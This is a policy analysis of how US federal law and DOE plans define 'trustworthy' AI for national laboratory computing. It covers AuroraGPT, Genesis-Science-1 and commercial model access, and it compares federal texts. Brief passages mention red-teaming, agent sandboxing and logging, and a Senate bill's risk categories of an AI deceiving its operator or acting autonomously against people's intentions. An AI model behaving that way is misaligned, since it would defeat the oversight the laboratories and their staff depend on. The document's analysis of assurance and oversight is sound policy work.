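# Trustworthy frontier AI on national laboratory computing: what the requirement would demand in practice

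## National laboratory AI systems and who builds them

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns or sponsors 17 national laboratories, whose research includes particle physics, batteries and nuclear weapons. Contractors run most of them. For example, UChicago Argonne, LLC runs Argonne National Laboratory. Several laboratories work mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists and operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, and DOE now wants to use both for artificial intelligence.

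A laboratory can train an AI model on its own computers, build one with a company, or give staff access to a commercial product. An official deciding whether such a system is trustworthy can examine only what the government can obtain, which ranges from the full training record to only the system's answers.

Argonne has gone furthest in public with the first route. Its main machine, Aurora, is an exascale computer, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) reports that Aurora opened to outside scientists in January 2025, two months after it took first place on HPL-MxP, a speed test built around the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne, said that training large language models for science was a big target for the machine.

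### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy (DOE) set out its first plan on this scale in July 2024, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). The plan had four pillars: data prepared for AI, computing, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI models, and applications. DOE promised "trustworthy foundation AI models" for science and energy in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted by others to particular jobs. DOE also wanted to use the new computers to study how AI systems behave at scale. The announcement contains no test for whether a model is trustworthy.

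Much of this plan returned under the next administration as the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to set up an American Science and Security Platform that joins supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, foundation models, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The President's science adviser provides general leadership across agencies, while Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, directs the programme.

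The order covers security in detail but does not contain the word "trustworthy". The Platform must meet classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity requirements, and the Secretary must vet outside users to the highest standards. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the Platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships. DOE may collect figures on how well the models perform in tests and how often they fail, but the order does not require the report to include them.

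DOE showed the Platform to the public on 22 July 2026, in a pre-recorded video at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single sign-on that lets people from laboratories, universities and companies log in with their own institution's identity, and a Model Access Gateway that lets them choose a frontier model and receive a key to it without waiting for procurement. Frontier AI here means general-purpose AI near the highest level of capability at the time, though federal documents do not all define it the same way. The Platform is also meant to offer simulation agents, laboratory datasets and DOE-built connectors between models and tools. The order had given the Secretary until 21 August to seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability on at least one national challenge. Outsiders cannot judge from a video how often a workflow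 succeeds.

The programme has grown quickly since. At the summit, DOE announced 278 team awards covering 342 institutions, all with access to the Platform. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects after a further round in October. Gil said more than 5,000 proposals had come in, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that around 70 organisations had joined the Genesis Mission Consortium by late November, up from about 40 in July. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion.

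Industry's share is $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens (the units of text by which companies meter their models) and similar contributions. Some of the firms providing models are also the firms whose models the laboratories would have to test. Public money is less certain. Wilkinson found that Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the programme and that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil said that funding limits the programme's scale, and he disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it.

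### Models, systems and the ways of testing them

A *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. A *system* is the model together with its tools, data, permissions, safeguards and users. The same model can be part of a harmless system that summarises papers and a dangerous one that controls a furnace, so tests of the model alone show little about how safe either system is. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. For example, it might write a simulation script, submit it to a supercomputer, read the output and decide what to run next.

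A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Many developers who publish the weights do not publish the training data.

An *evaluation* is any test that produces evidence about what a model or system does. One common form is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. Benchmarks vary in quality. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a set of slides on Argonne's work, describes an astronomy benchmark of 4,425 multiple-choice questions that an AI model wrote from 885 review articles. Researchers had checked 200 of the questions by hand, and Thakur judged the test almost or probably saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately attack a system to find ways to make it do harm or break its rules. A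 successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but testers who find none may have missed one that more time or access would have revealed.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs a stated task under stated conditions. An average score can obscure this. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark may solve the same four-fifths of the problems every time, or it may solve each problem four times out of five, and a scientist would use those two models very differently. *Assurance* is the work of turning all such evidence into justified confidence. It usually produces an *assurance case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

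### Models trained on laboratory computers

AuroraGPT is Argonne's attempt to develop its own series of language models for science. The laboratory pays for it from its internal research fund, according to Thakur, and the project also received computing time under INCITE, a DOE programme that allots supercomputer hours to outside and in-house teams. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes how the team took the design of Meta's Llama 3, changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's chips, and trained the result on 2 trillion tokens. Much of the work went into supporting software. For example, indexing that much text took about an hour before each run until the programmers cut this to two minutes.

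The project's models remain small. Its stated range is 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, but the model trained on 2 trillion tokens has 7 billion. Another set of slides, also titled *AuroraGPT*, shows that this model was trained on 64 of Aurora's nodes, and that a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 7 trillion tokens with up to 520 nodes. In a project summary, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility called AuroraGPT a "pilot project" for developing methods, which seems fair. When Thakur spoke in September 2025, Argonne's staff could use four AuroraGPT variants alongside a 405-billion-parameter Llama model through the laboratory's inference service, which runs trained models on request.

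Argonne has a record of how AuroraGPT was trained, which a customer of a commercial model lacks. Its researchers chose the text collections, saved copies of the model at intervals during training, and kept the curves that show where training became unstable. If AuroraGPT answers a test question correctly, they can search the training text to see whether the question was already in it. If it gets some branch of chemistry wrong, they can check what the training text contained on that subject. Argonne National Laboratory's *About AuroraGPT* still listed eight working groups in 2026. One of them tests skills, trustworthiness and safety with published suites such as TrustLLM and WMDP. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The group belongs to the project it evaluates, so DOE would still need someone else to check its findings.

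The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, links several DOE laboratories with industry and universities for similar purposes. Its first resources, released in October 2026, were instructions for using AI and did not include a trained model. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of guidance and workflows that AI coding tools can use, covering AI safety, the evaluation and monitoring of agents, and data governance. A researcher might ask a coding assistant to assess the safety of some software, and the assistant would follow the package's procedure. *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* lists ten contributing laboratories. The package could well make testing more uniform between laboratories, but it does not settle who tests the assistant that carries out the procedure.

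### A model built jointly with a company: Genesis-Science-1

On 22 July 2026, DOE and Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. Arcee, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, first adapted other developers' models and later began training its own. Its largest released model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token, and the company puts the cost of its entire 2025 model range at about $20 million, according to The Next Web's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026). Genesis-Science-1 is to be in the trillion-parameter class.

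According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company handles the computing, all stages of training and the software around the model. It also selects the training data, runs the evaluations and releases the model. DOE's scientists supply reviewed data, run logs and research software, define typical research tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) adds that the company had already secured the computing. Neither announcement names the machines or indicates that a laboratory supercomputer will train the model. Laboratories would use their own computers later, to run the model after downloading its weights.

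Outsiders can also contribute through the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider program that includes the model. The Department of Energy (2026) announced it on 7 August, a little over two weeks after the model's launch, and Argonne hosts the application portal. The department invites scientific text, code, worked examples and "held-out" evaluations, which developers keep out of the training data so that the model cannot have learned the answers. Reviewers put each application through five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. Selected applicants get early access to evaluate the system as it develops. This is an advantage over waiting for the finished product, because faults found before release may still be corrected.

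The system around the model gets as much attention in the plans as the model does. The system is to run approved tools in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), record prompts, tool calls and code changes, and leave decisions on safety, security, publication and resource use to people. It is not to have blanket access to Department of Energy (DOE) computers. These are intentions written by the company that has to carry them out. In DOE's *About Genesis-Science-1*, Gil calls the model "answerable to the scientists" whose work goes into it. But Arcee conducts the release, and the published division of work includes no stated power for DOE scientists to stop it.

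Arcee promised the weights of Genesis-Science-1, a technical report and public demonstrations by the end of 2026. The schedule was tight, because the first contributors of material for the later stages of training had until 14 September to deliver it. No release was known by late November, so the model can only be judged as a plan.

Open weights would let laboratories keep a single version of a model unchanged for years and run it where no data leaves the building, as they may need to do. They would also leave the laboratories with more work. The Department of Energy states that the institution responsible for the work must still design and enforce permissions, evaluations, audit logs and the other controls. A laboratory that retrains the model for its own field has in effect made a new one, which needs testing again. No one can recall the weights after publication if a danger emerges.

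### Commercial models for laboratory staff

The third route is the quickest. With the Model Access Gateway, a researcher can use a company's frontier model within minutes, and the laboratories need not train or maintain anything. However, the laboratories cannot inspect much. When the company serves the model from its own computers, it holds the weights, training data and internal test results, and it can replace the model with a newer version when it chooses.

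Staff can still gather evidence by testing models from outside. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. Thakur counts more than 2,800 problems and more than 15,000 assessed responses. Few commercial evaluations have had so many working scientists assess the answers. But the participants were volunteers who picked their own problems, OpenAI had people in the rooms, and one purpose of the day was to help the companies improve their models. The results are useful for seeing where scientists found the models strong or weak, but not for estimating an error rate. Both companies have since replaced those models, and the results do not apply to the newer ones.

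A laboratory can get more control by running a company's open-weight model on its own machines. Argonne does this on a large scale. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reported in May that the laboratory's inference service uses Aurora and two smaller clusters, Sophia and Metis. The models available in September 2025 included some from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba. Argonne can freeze a version, log every request and repeat a test as often as it likes, but it cannot see what went into a model's training unless the developer has published that. DOE seems aware of this gap, since it asks organisations that offer base models to the open-models initiative for "transparent provenance".

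Classified work would also require the government to run its own copy of a commercial model in an approved environment, with staff to operate it, because prompts that contain secrets cannot be sent to a vendor's ordinary servers. The vendor could then no longer see how people use the model and where it fails, as it usually does, and only people with clearance could test it on the real tasks. If the model is closed, the government might have a working copy but no right to examine its internals.

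### Who holds the evidence

The published plans contain no single list of who is responsible for each kind of system. Responsibility mostly has to follow from control, so whoever chose the training data is responsible for the model, and whoever gave the model tools and a task is responsible for the system.

| | Trained by a laboratory | Built jointly with a company | Commercial model for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
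| Example | AuroraGPT | Genesis-Science-1 (planned) | Models on the Model Access Gateway |
| Who trains | Argonne | Arcee, with computing it secured | The company |
| Who hosts | Argonne | Any laboratory or outsider, after release | The company, or a laboratory that holds a copy |
| Who tests | The project's own evaluation group | Arcee, with DOE scientists who design tests and validate results | The company; laboratories from outside |
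| Who uses it | Argonne staff and users of its computers | Laboratories and the public | Laboratory staff and partner teams |
| Who answers for it | The laboratory's contractor, under DOE | Arcee for the model, each laboratory for its own system | The company for the model, the laboratory for its use |
| Evidence the government can obtain | Training data, saved copies, weights, logs, test results | Weights, technical report, early test access; training records if the agreement grants them | Outputs, its own logs, company reports; more only by contract |

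The government knows least about the frontier models offered through the gateway, which are the most capable ones available to scientists. It can examine AuroraGPT from end to end, but few scientists would pick a 7-billion-parameter model for their hardest problems when they could use a frontier one. Genesis-Science-1 could narrow this gap if it comes out as planned, but what DOE could learn about its training would still depend on what Arcee agreed to hand over.

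The second and third routes therefore depend heavily on the contract. The executive order of November 2025 already directs the Secretary to write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on data use and model sharing, and to set rules on ownership, security and the vetting of users. DOE could use the same agreements to obtain three things the order does not require: training records, advance notice when a company changes a model, and the right to test it before staff rely on it.

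## How US federal law and policy define trustworthy AI

The word "trustworthy" has appeared in federal AI policy since at least 2020, but no single definition applies to every agency. Congress, the White House, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have each listed properties that AI systems should have. OMB oversees how agencies spend money and use technology, and NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Their lists mostly agree on safety and security but differ on how much it matters whether a system's answers are correct, which is what a scientist would ask about first. Several of these texts also exempt scientific research or the contractors who run laboratories, so a rule that applies to an AI system at DOE headquarters may not apply to the same system at Argonne.

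### The 2020 statute and executive order

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence act, gave NIST two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, of which the Act lists twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. Congress did not define any of them. Bias is presumably on the list as something to control. In engineering, *verification* means checking a system against its specification, and *validation* means checking that it does the job people need it for.

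The Act also set up an AI research programme at DOE whose subjects include trustworthy AI. That subject covers explaining how algorithms reach their results, finding and reducing bias, and safety and robustness, which includes assurance, verification, validation, security and control. These terms are closer to laboratory work than most of those in later orders. But the Act only directs DOE to fund research into trustworthy AI, and sets no standard for the AI systems that DOE itself uses.

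President Trump had signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on 3 December 2020, about a month before the Act became law. The order applies to AI that agencies use themselves and sets nine principles. Agencies must use AI lawfully, and for purposes where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks. The AI must be accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; and understandable to the people who work with it. The remaining principles cover traceable responsibility, regular monitoring, transparency and accountability.

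Under the principle on accuracy, agencies must use AI only for the purposes for which developers trained it. That rule suits a model that detects weld defects but is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developer had no particular use in mind. The order exempts national security systems and AI research and development, although researchers should consider its principles when working on AI that agencies may later use.

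### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- *Valid and reliable.* The system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on meeting them for a stated time under stated conditions.
- *Safe.* Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
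- *Secure and resilient.* It withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or recovers from them.
- *Accountable and transparent.* People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them.
- *Explainable and interpretable.* People can find out how the system produced an output and what the output means for their task.
- *Privacy-enhanced.* It protects personal information and people's control over it.
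- *Fair, with harmful bias managed.* Its developers and users look for harmful bias and reduce it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. Its definition of validation, taken from an international standard, requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so nobody can validate a model in general. A laboratory that validated a model for sorting microscope images would have to validate it again before using it to set the temperature of a furnace.

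NIST's framework is voluntary. NIST acknowledges that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, for instance when a more interpretable model predicts less accurately, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Two laboratories could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for a revision of NIST's framework that would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is one of the framework's seven characteristics, though the part on fairness would be the most likely to change. It is unclear whether NIST has finished the revision. In its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the Department of Energy (DOE) promises further steps to adopt NIST's supplement on generative AI and the playbook that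 accompanies the framework. DOE's May 2026 acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), still refers contracting officers to the framework's guidance, without giving a version or mentioning a revision.

### The revoked 2023 order and the national security memoranda

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI on 30 October 2023. DOE's FASST plan later used the same three adjectives. The order defined dozens of terms but not "trustworthy". It directed DOE to build tools and testbeds to evaluate whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological and similar threats. It also required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training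 rather than the accuracy of the model's answers.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the order's instructions to DOE, but the 2020 statute, Executive Order 13960 and NIST's framework remained.

Most of the other texts exempt national security systems, which are government information systems for intelligence, military operations, nuclear security and similar work. A memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 covered AI in national security and had "trustworthiness" in its title. Its legal status is unclear. Trump's revocation order also started a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and on 5 June 2026 Trump issued his own memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service does not state whether NSPM-11 repeals the 2024 memorandum, but officials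 would have to treat the newer one as current policy.

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that it operates within the law. *Steerable* and *controllable* both concern whether people can direct and stop a system, which would matter a great deal for an agent working inside a weapons laboratory. The four adjectives don't cover fairness or explanation. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift from AI safety to AI security in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same week.

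### OMB's rules for using and buying AI

Civilian agencies take most of their instructions on AI from OMB memoranda. The main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), replaced a Biden-era memorandum and directed agencies to adopt AI faster. It still requires them to make their use of AI "trustworthy, secure, and accountable" in accordance with Executive Order 13960, so the order's 2020 principles have outlasted two changes of administration.

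The strictest requirements apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, credit and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets such as classified information. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks the output.

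Vought presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact. Several would be familiar at a laboratory, including robots that could seriously injure someone, the design or use of hazardous chemicals and biological agents, the design and testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed, and control of access to government facilities. An official who thinks a particular use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

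Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. They must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system after deployment, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight, give affected people a way to obtain human review or appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public submit feedback. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if certified by the chief AI officer, who can also waive individual requirements.

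The impact assessment comes closest to an argument for trusting a system. It covers the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the agency's current process, and the quality of the data and its fitness for that purpose. It must also include possible effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development. A named person then signs to accept the risk. If an agency cannot see a model's code or data, it must test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the answers or sending test data to the vendor. A laboratory would have to test the commercial models on the Genesis platform this way.

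Much of M-25-21 concerns members of the public who are subject to government decisions. A right of appeal, for example, helps someone whose benefit claim an algorithm has rejected, but not a physicist whose simulation agent has chosen the wrong boundary conditions. The practices on testing, monitoring and oversight apply much better to laboratory work.

OMB issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, on the same day. According to the National Law Review, it applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. One of its main protections bars vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also encourages agencies to require updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components during a contract. DOE could use such a requirement to get notice of model changes.

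### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, introduced a different test in July 2025. It applies to large language models that agencies buy and sets two Unbiased AI Principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order allows for technical limits and permits exceptions for national security systems, according to *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy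 documents.

OMB turned the principles into contract requirements that December in memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), links them to the policy of promoting "trustworthy" AI. Under the heading "Minimum Threshold", it lists four things an agency must request from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. The threshold includes no performance score, so a vendor could supply all four for a model that fails most chemistry questions, although the documents might well reveal this.

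An agency can ask for more if the use calls for it, including training methods that affect factual accuracy, the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, results of political bias tests, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. One way to test for bias is to give a model pairs of prompts on a political topic and compare how it treats each side. Where practicable, agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

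These terms have more force than most of the federal texts on trustworthy AI. Agencies must make the relevant requirements material to payment and eligibility under the contract, and can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

OMB's requirements depend on how an agency obtained the model. An agency that develops its own language model must consider whether to apply the principles, and OMB expects it to document how it trained and evaluated the model, what controls it built in and how it uses feedback. The contract requirements do not apply to a model obtained under a free, open-source licence, but OMB still expects the agency to check the model against the principles before using it. Genesis-Science-1 might well fall under this provision if Arcee releases it under such a licence.

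DOE's acquisition letter of 8 May 2026 implements M-26-04. It came eight weeks after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The letter covers more than political bias. The office requesting the AI must first assess its impact, and solicitations should include the intended use and its limits, a plan for testing bias, the origin of the data, and "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". Before deployment, the system must be tested for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness.

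The letter also defines "Trustworthy AI". The Department of Energy (DOE) treats the term as roughly interchangeable with "Responsible AI" and lists explainability, fairness, robustness, safety, privacy and security as examples of what it emphasises. The definition omits accuracy, which the letter covers separately as a purchasing requirement. It also omits validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base of trustworthiness. These omissions may only reflect loose drafting, since the list gives examples, but a department with 17 laboratories might have been expected to put accuracy first.

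### The Genesis order and the bills in Congress

None of these texts specifically addresses AI on laboratory supercomputers. The Genesis order does, but it never uses the word "trustworthy". Besides setting security requirements, it calls for tracking where the initial data and models came from. It also gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI, including the technical and operational standards that such work needs. The order itself contains no evaluation standard, but those technical and operational standards, if they are written, could give a laboratory more guidance on acceptable performance than the general federal definitions do.

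The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have made the FASST programme law. Among other things, it directed the Secretary of Energy to develop the hardware and software needed for "trustworthy and secure interoperable frontier AI systems" that use the computers of DOE and its laboratories. The phrase in the introduced bill was "trustworthy frontier AI systems", and the committee added "secure" and "interoperable" before it reported the bill to the full Senate on 21 November.

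The bill defines frontier AI and alignment (research that aims to make AI behave as people intend) but not "trustworthy". It lists "reliability", "safety" and "trustworthiness" as separate research subjects, whereas NIST treats reliability and safety as parts of trustworthiness. The bill's definition of frontier AI is also awkward, because it covers models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which no existing model can do, and any model with more than a trillion parameters, regardless of how well it works.

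The U.S. Senate bill was more specific about danger. It would have required DOE to classify risks, including helping with nuclear weapons information, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against people's intentions. As introduced, the bill also authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years and at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories. It would have given DOE far more work on trustworthy AI and left the department to define the term.

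The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), from the same autumn, stayed closer to existing law. It would have rewritten the DOE research programme from the 2020 statute, describing trustworthy AI research as covering explainability, bias, and safety and robustness. It would also have required the Secretary to issue any necessary risk policies in line with NIST's framework. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

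No direct successor to the Senate bill appears to have followed in 2026. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* page shows that two Republican co-sponsors joined a December 2025 House bill that would give the Genesis order the force of law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft with a title on governing frontier AI, not a DOE research bill. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that Congress provided $150 million for DOE's civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for NNSA in the 2025 budget law.

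### Who has to comply

DOE is a federal agency, so M-25-21 and M-26-04 bind its headquarters and programme offices. But M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, which include 16 of the 17 national laboratories. Federal employees run the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

The wording of that exclusion leaves some doubt about which laboratories it covers. Vought describes it as covering contractor-operated facilities, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". The natural reading is that all contractor-operated facilities are outside the definition and that defence laboratories are one example. DOE's acquisition letter paraphrases the exclusion more narrowly, as covering contractor-operated facilities engaged in national defence research and production. Under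 that version, Los Alamos would be outside the definition, but a laboratory that does mostly open science might not be.

M-25-21 also covers AI developed, used or acquired on behalf of an agency, so it can apply to a laboratory's AI when the laboratory is working for DOE. If DOE asks Argonne to build a system that helps federal staff review permits, having a contractor write the code does not exempt DOE from the memorandum.

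The Department of Energy (DOE) acquisition letter does not currently apply to management and operating contracts, the kind under which companies and universities run laboratories. It therefore does not yet require a laboratory to set an accuracy threshold when it buys AI under such a contract. DOE cites the difficulty of applying the policy to basic and applied research and promises further guidance. Companies have also promised to contribute model access to the Genesis platform. M-26-04 applies to language models that agencies procure, and it is unclear whether every contribution would count as procurement.

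M-25-21 exempts the use of AI to carry out basic or applied research, unless the purpose of the research is to develop a particular AI application for agency use. A chemist who uses a language model to look for a new battery electrolyte is outside the memorandum, even if she works directly for DOE. This exemption can conflict with the list of high-impact uses. AI that designs hazardous chemicals is on the list, but the memorandum may not apply at all if the design is part of ordinary research. It is harder to say whether the memorandum covers a robot in a research laboratory, because the danger to a nearby technician is the same whether or not the exemption applies.

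A research exemption is reasonable because scientists often test methods that do not work yet, and an appeal process or public consultation would add little to a simulation study. But much laboratory AI is now infrastructure that thousands of people share, and maintaining such a service looks less like research than testing a new algorithm does. The texts do not make clear when a research tool becomes operational.

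DOE can also bind a laboratory through its management contract, which lists the DOE directives the contractor must follow. DOE already has a general policy on generative AI, *DOE P 203.1* (2025). It does not normally apply to recipients of DOE grants or to technology-transfer agreements that a laboratory funds, and it recognises that research may need special consideration. The policy makes human users ultimately responsible and requires a security official to approve an assessment of open-source or in-house models that fall outside the usual federal cloud approvals. DOE's acquisition letter still listed the policy as a reference in May 2026.

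DOE's compliance plan for M-25-21 limits membership of the department's AI Governance Board to federal employees. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board, which must meet at least once a year. Laboratory experts may offer individual advice but cannot take part in the board's decisions, and DOE discourages regular attendance by the same outsiders. These limits protect the board from contractors who might profit from its rules, but they also deny a vote to many of the people who know most about scientific AI. DOE relies on the owners of each AI use to report whether it is high-impact, and gives them a checklist to help. One of the board's stated tasks is to promote accreditation bodies that would develop "Nuclear Quality standards for AI", which suggests that DOE has at least considered something stricter than general principles.

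M-25-21, M-26-04 and DOE's acquisition letter do not cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. The main public policy for these systems is now NSPM-11, and classified and departmental rules also apply. Not every computer at a weapons laboratory is a national security system, so one laboratory may have to follow more than one set of rules.

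### Three meanings of the word

The various lists reflect three different ideas of what makes AI trustworthy. One is that the system should be safe and respect people's rights. The 2020 order, most of NIST's characteristics and M-25-21 reflect this idea. An argument for it is that an accurate system may still do serious harm, for example by exposing personal data or by moving a robotic arm while someone is within reach. It has also produced the most developed procedures, with assessments, reviewers and signatures. Its weakness for science is that a wrong result may waste months of experiments without triggering any rule about civil liberties or injury.

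Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 rest on a different idea, that a trustworthy model is truthful and politically neutral. Neutrality is often irrelevant to physics, but truth-seeking is close to what scientists want, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty suits a laboratory better than much of M-25-21. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. One objection is that compliance is hard to prove, because people disagree about which judgments are ideological, and a model can pass a test of political balance and still fabricate a crystal structure. The principles also apply mainly to language models, so a neural network that predicts material properties from numerical data might not be covered at all.

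The remaining idea is scientific credibility, which means that a result deserves trust if other people can check it, repeat it and state how far off it might be. Laboratories have long judged simulation codes this way, through verification, validation and estimates of uncertainty. The idea appears in the research programme of the 2020 statute and in NIST's "valid and reliable", and it is probably what DOE meant when it promised trustworthy foundation models for science. It does not cover everything either, because a model could predict the toxicity of new compounds very accurately and help someone make a weapon with them.

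Suppose a language model estimates the melting point of a salt mixture for a reactor experiment and is wrong by 60 degrees. The model might be fair and politically neutral, and its vendor might have supplied every document on OMB's list, but it is still not trustworthy for that experiment. For most laboratory work, scientific credibility has to come first, though a system must also be safe and secure however good its predictions are. Unfortunately, scientific credibility is also the meaning of "trustworthy" with the fewest binding rules.

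### Whether any text sets a pass mark

No federal text sets a numerical threshold for a trustworthy laboratory AI system. The numbers that do appear, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the revoked order and the trillion parameters in the Senate bill, measure how large a model is. Executive Order 14409 also calls for a classified benchmarking process that could use numerical cut-offs, but that process is meant to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities.

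DOE's acquisition letter tells buyers to set minimum thresholds, but it gives no figures and does not yet apply to laboratory management contracts. M-25-21 is vaguer, requiring an agency to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing at an "appropriate level". Its impact assessment compares the AI with the agency's existing process, which officials could choose to use as a minimum standard.

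A single federal numerical threshold would make little sense, because an error rate of 5% may be tolerable in a tool that suggests papers to read but too high in one that controls a furnace. But without any threshold, an official can call almost any system trustworthy, and nobody can show that it has failed. Someone at DOE or the laboratory has to set the threshold for each use, and the federal texts give them little guidance, as the table shows.

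| Text | Properties | Legal force | Scope | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Twelve aspects, including safety, robustness, fairness and validation | Statute | NIST's framework and DOE research; not a standard for DOE's own systems | None |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Nine principles, including accuracy, safety and accountability | In force for agencies | Agencies' own AI; excludes research and national security systems | None |
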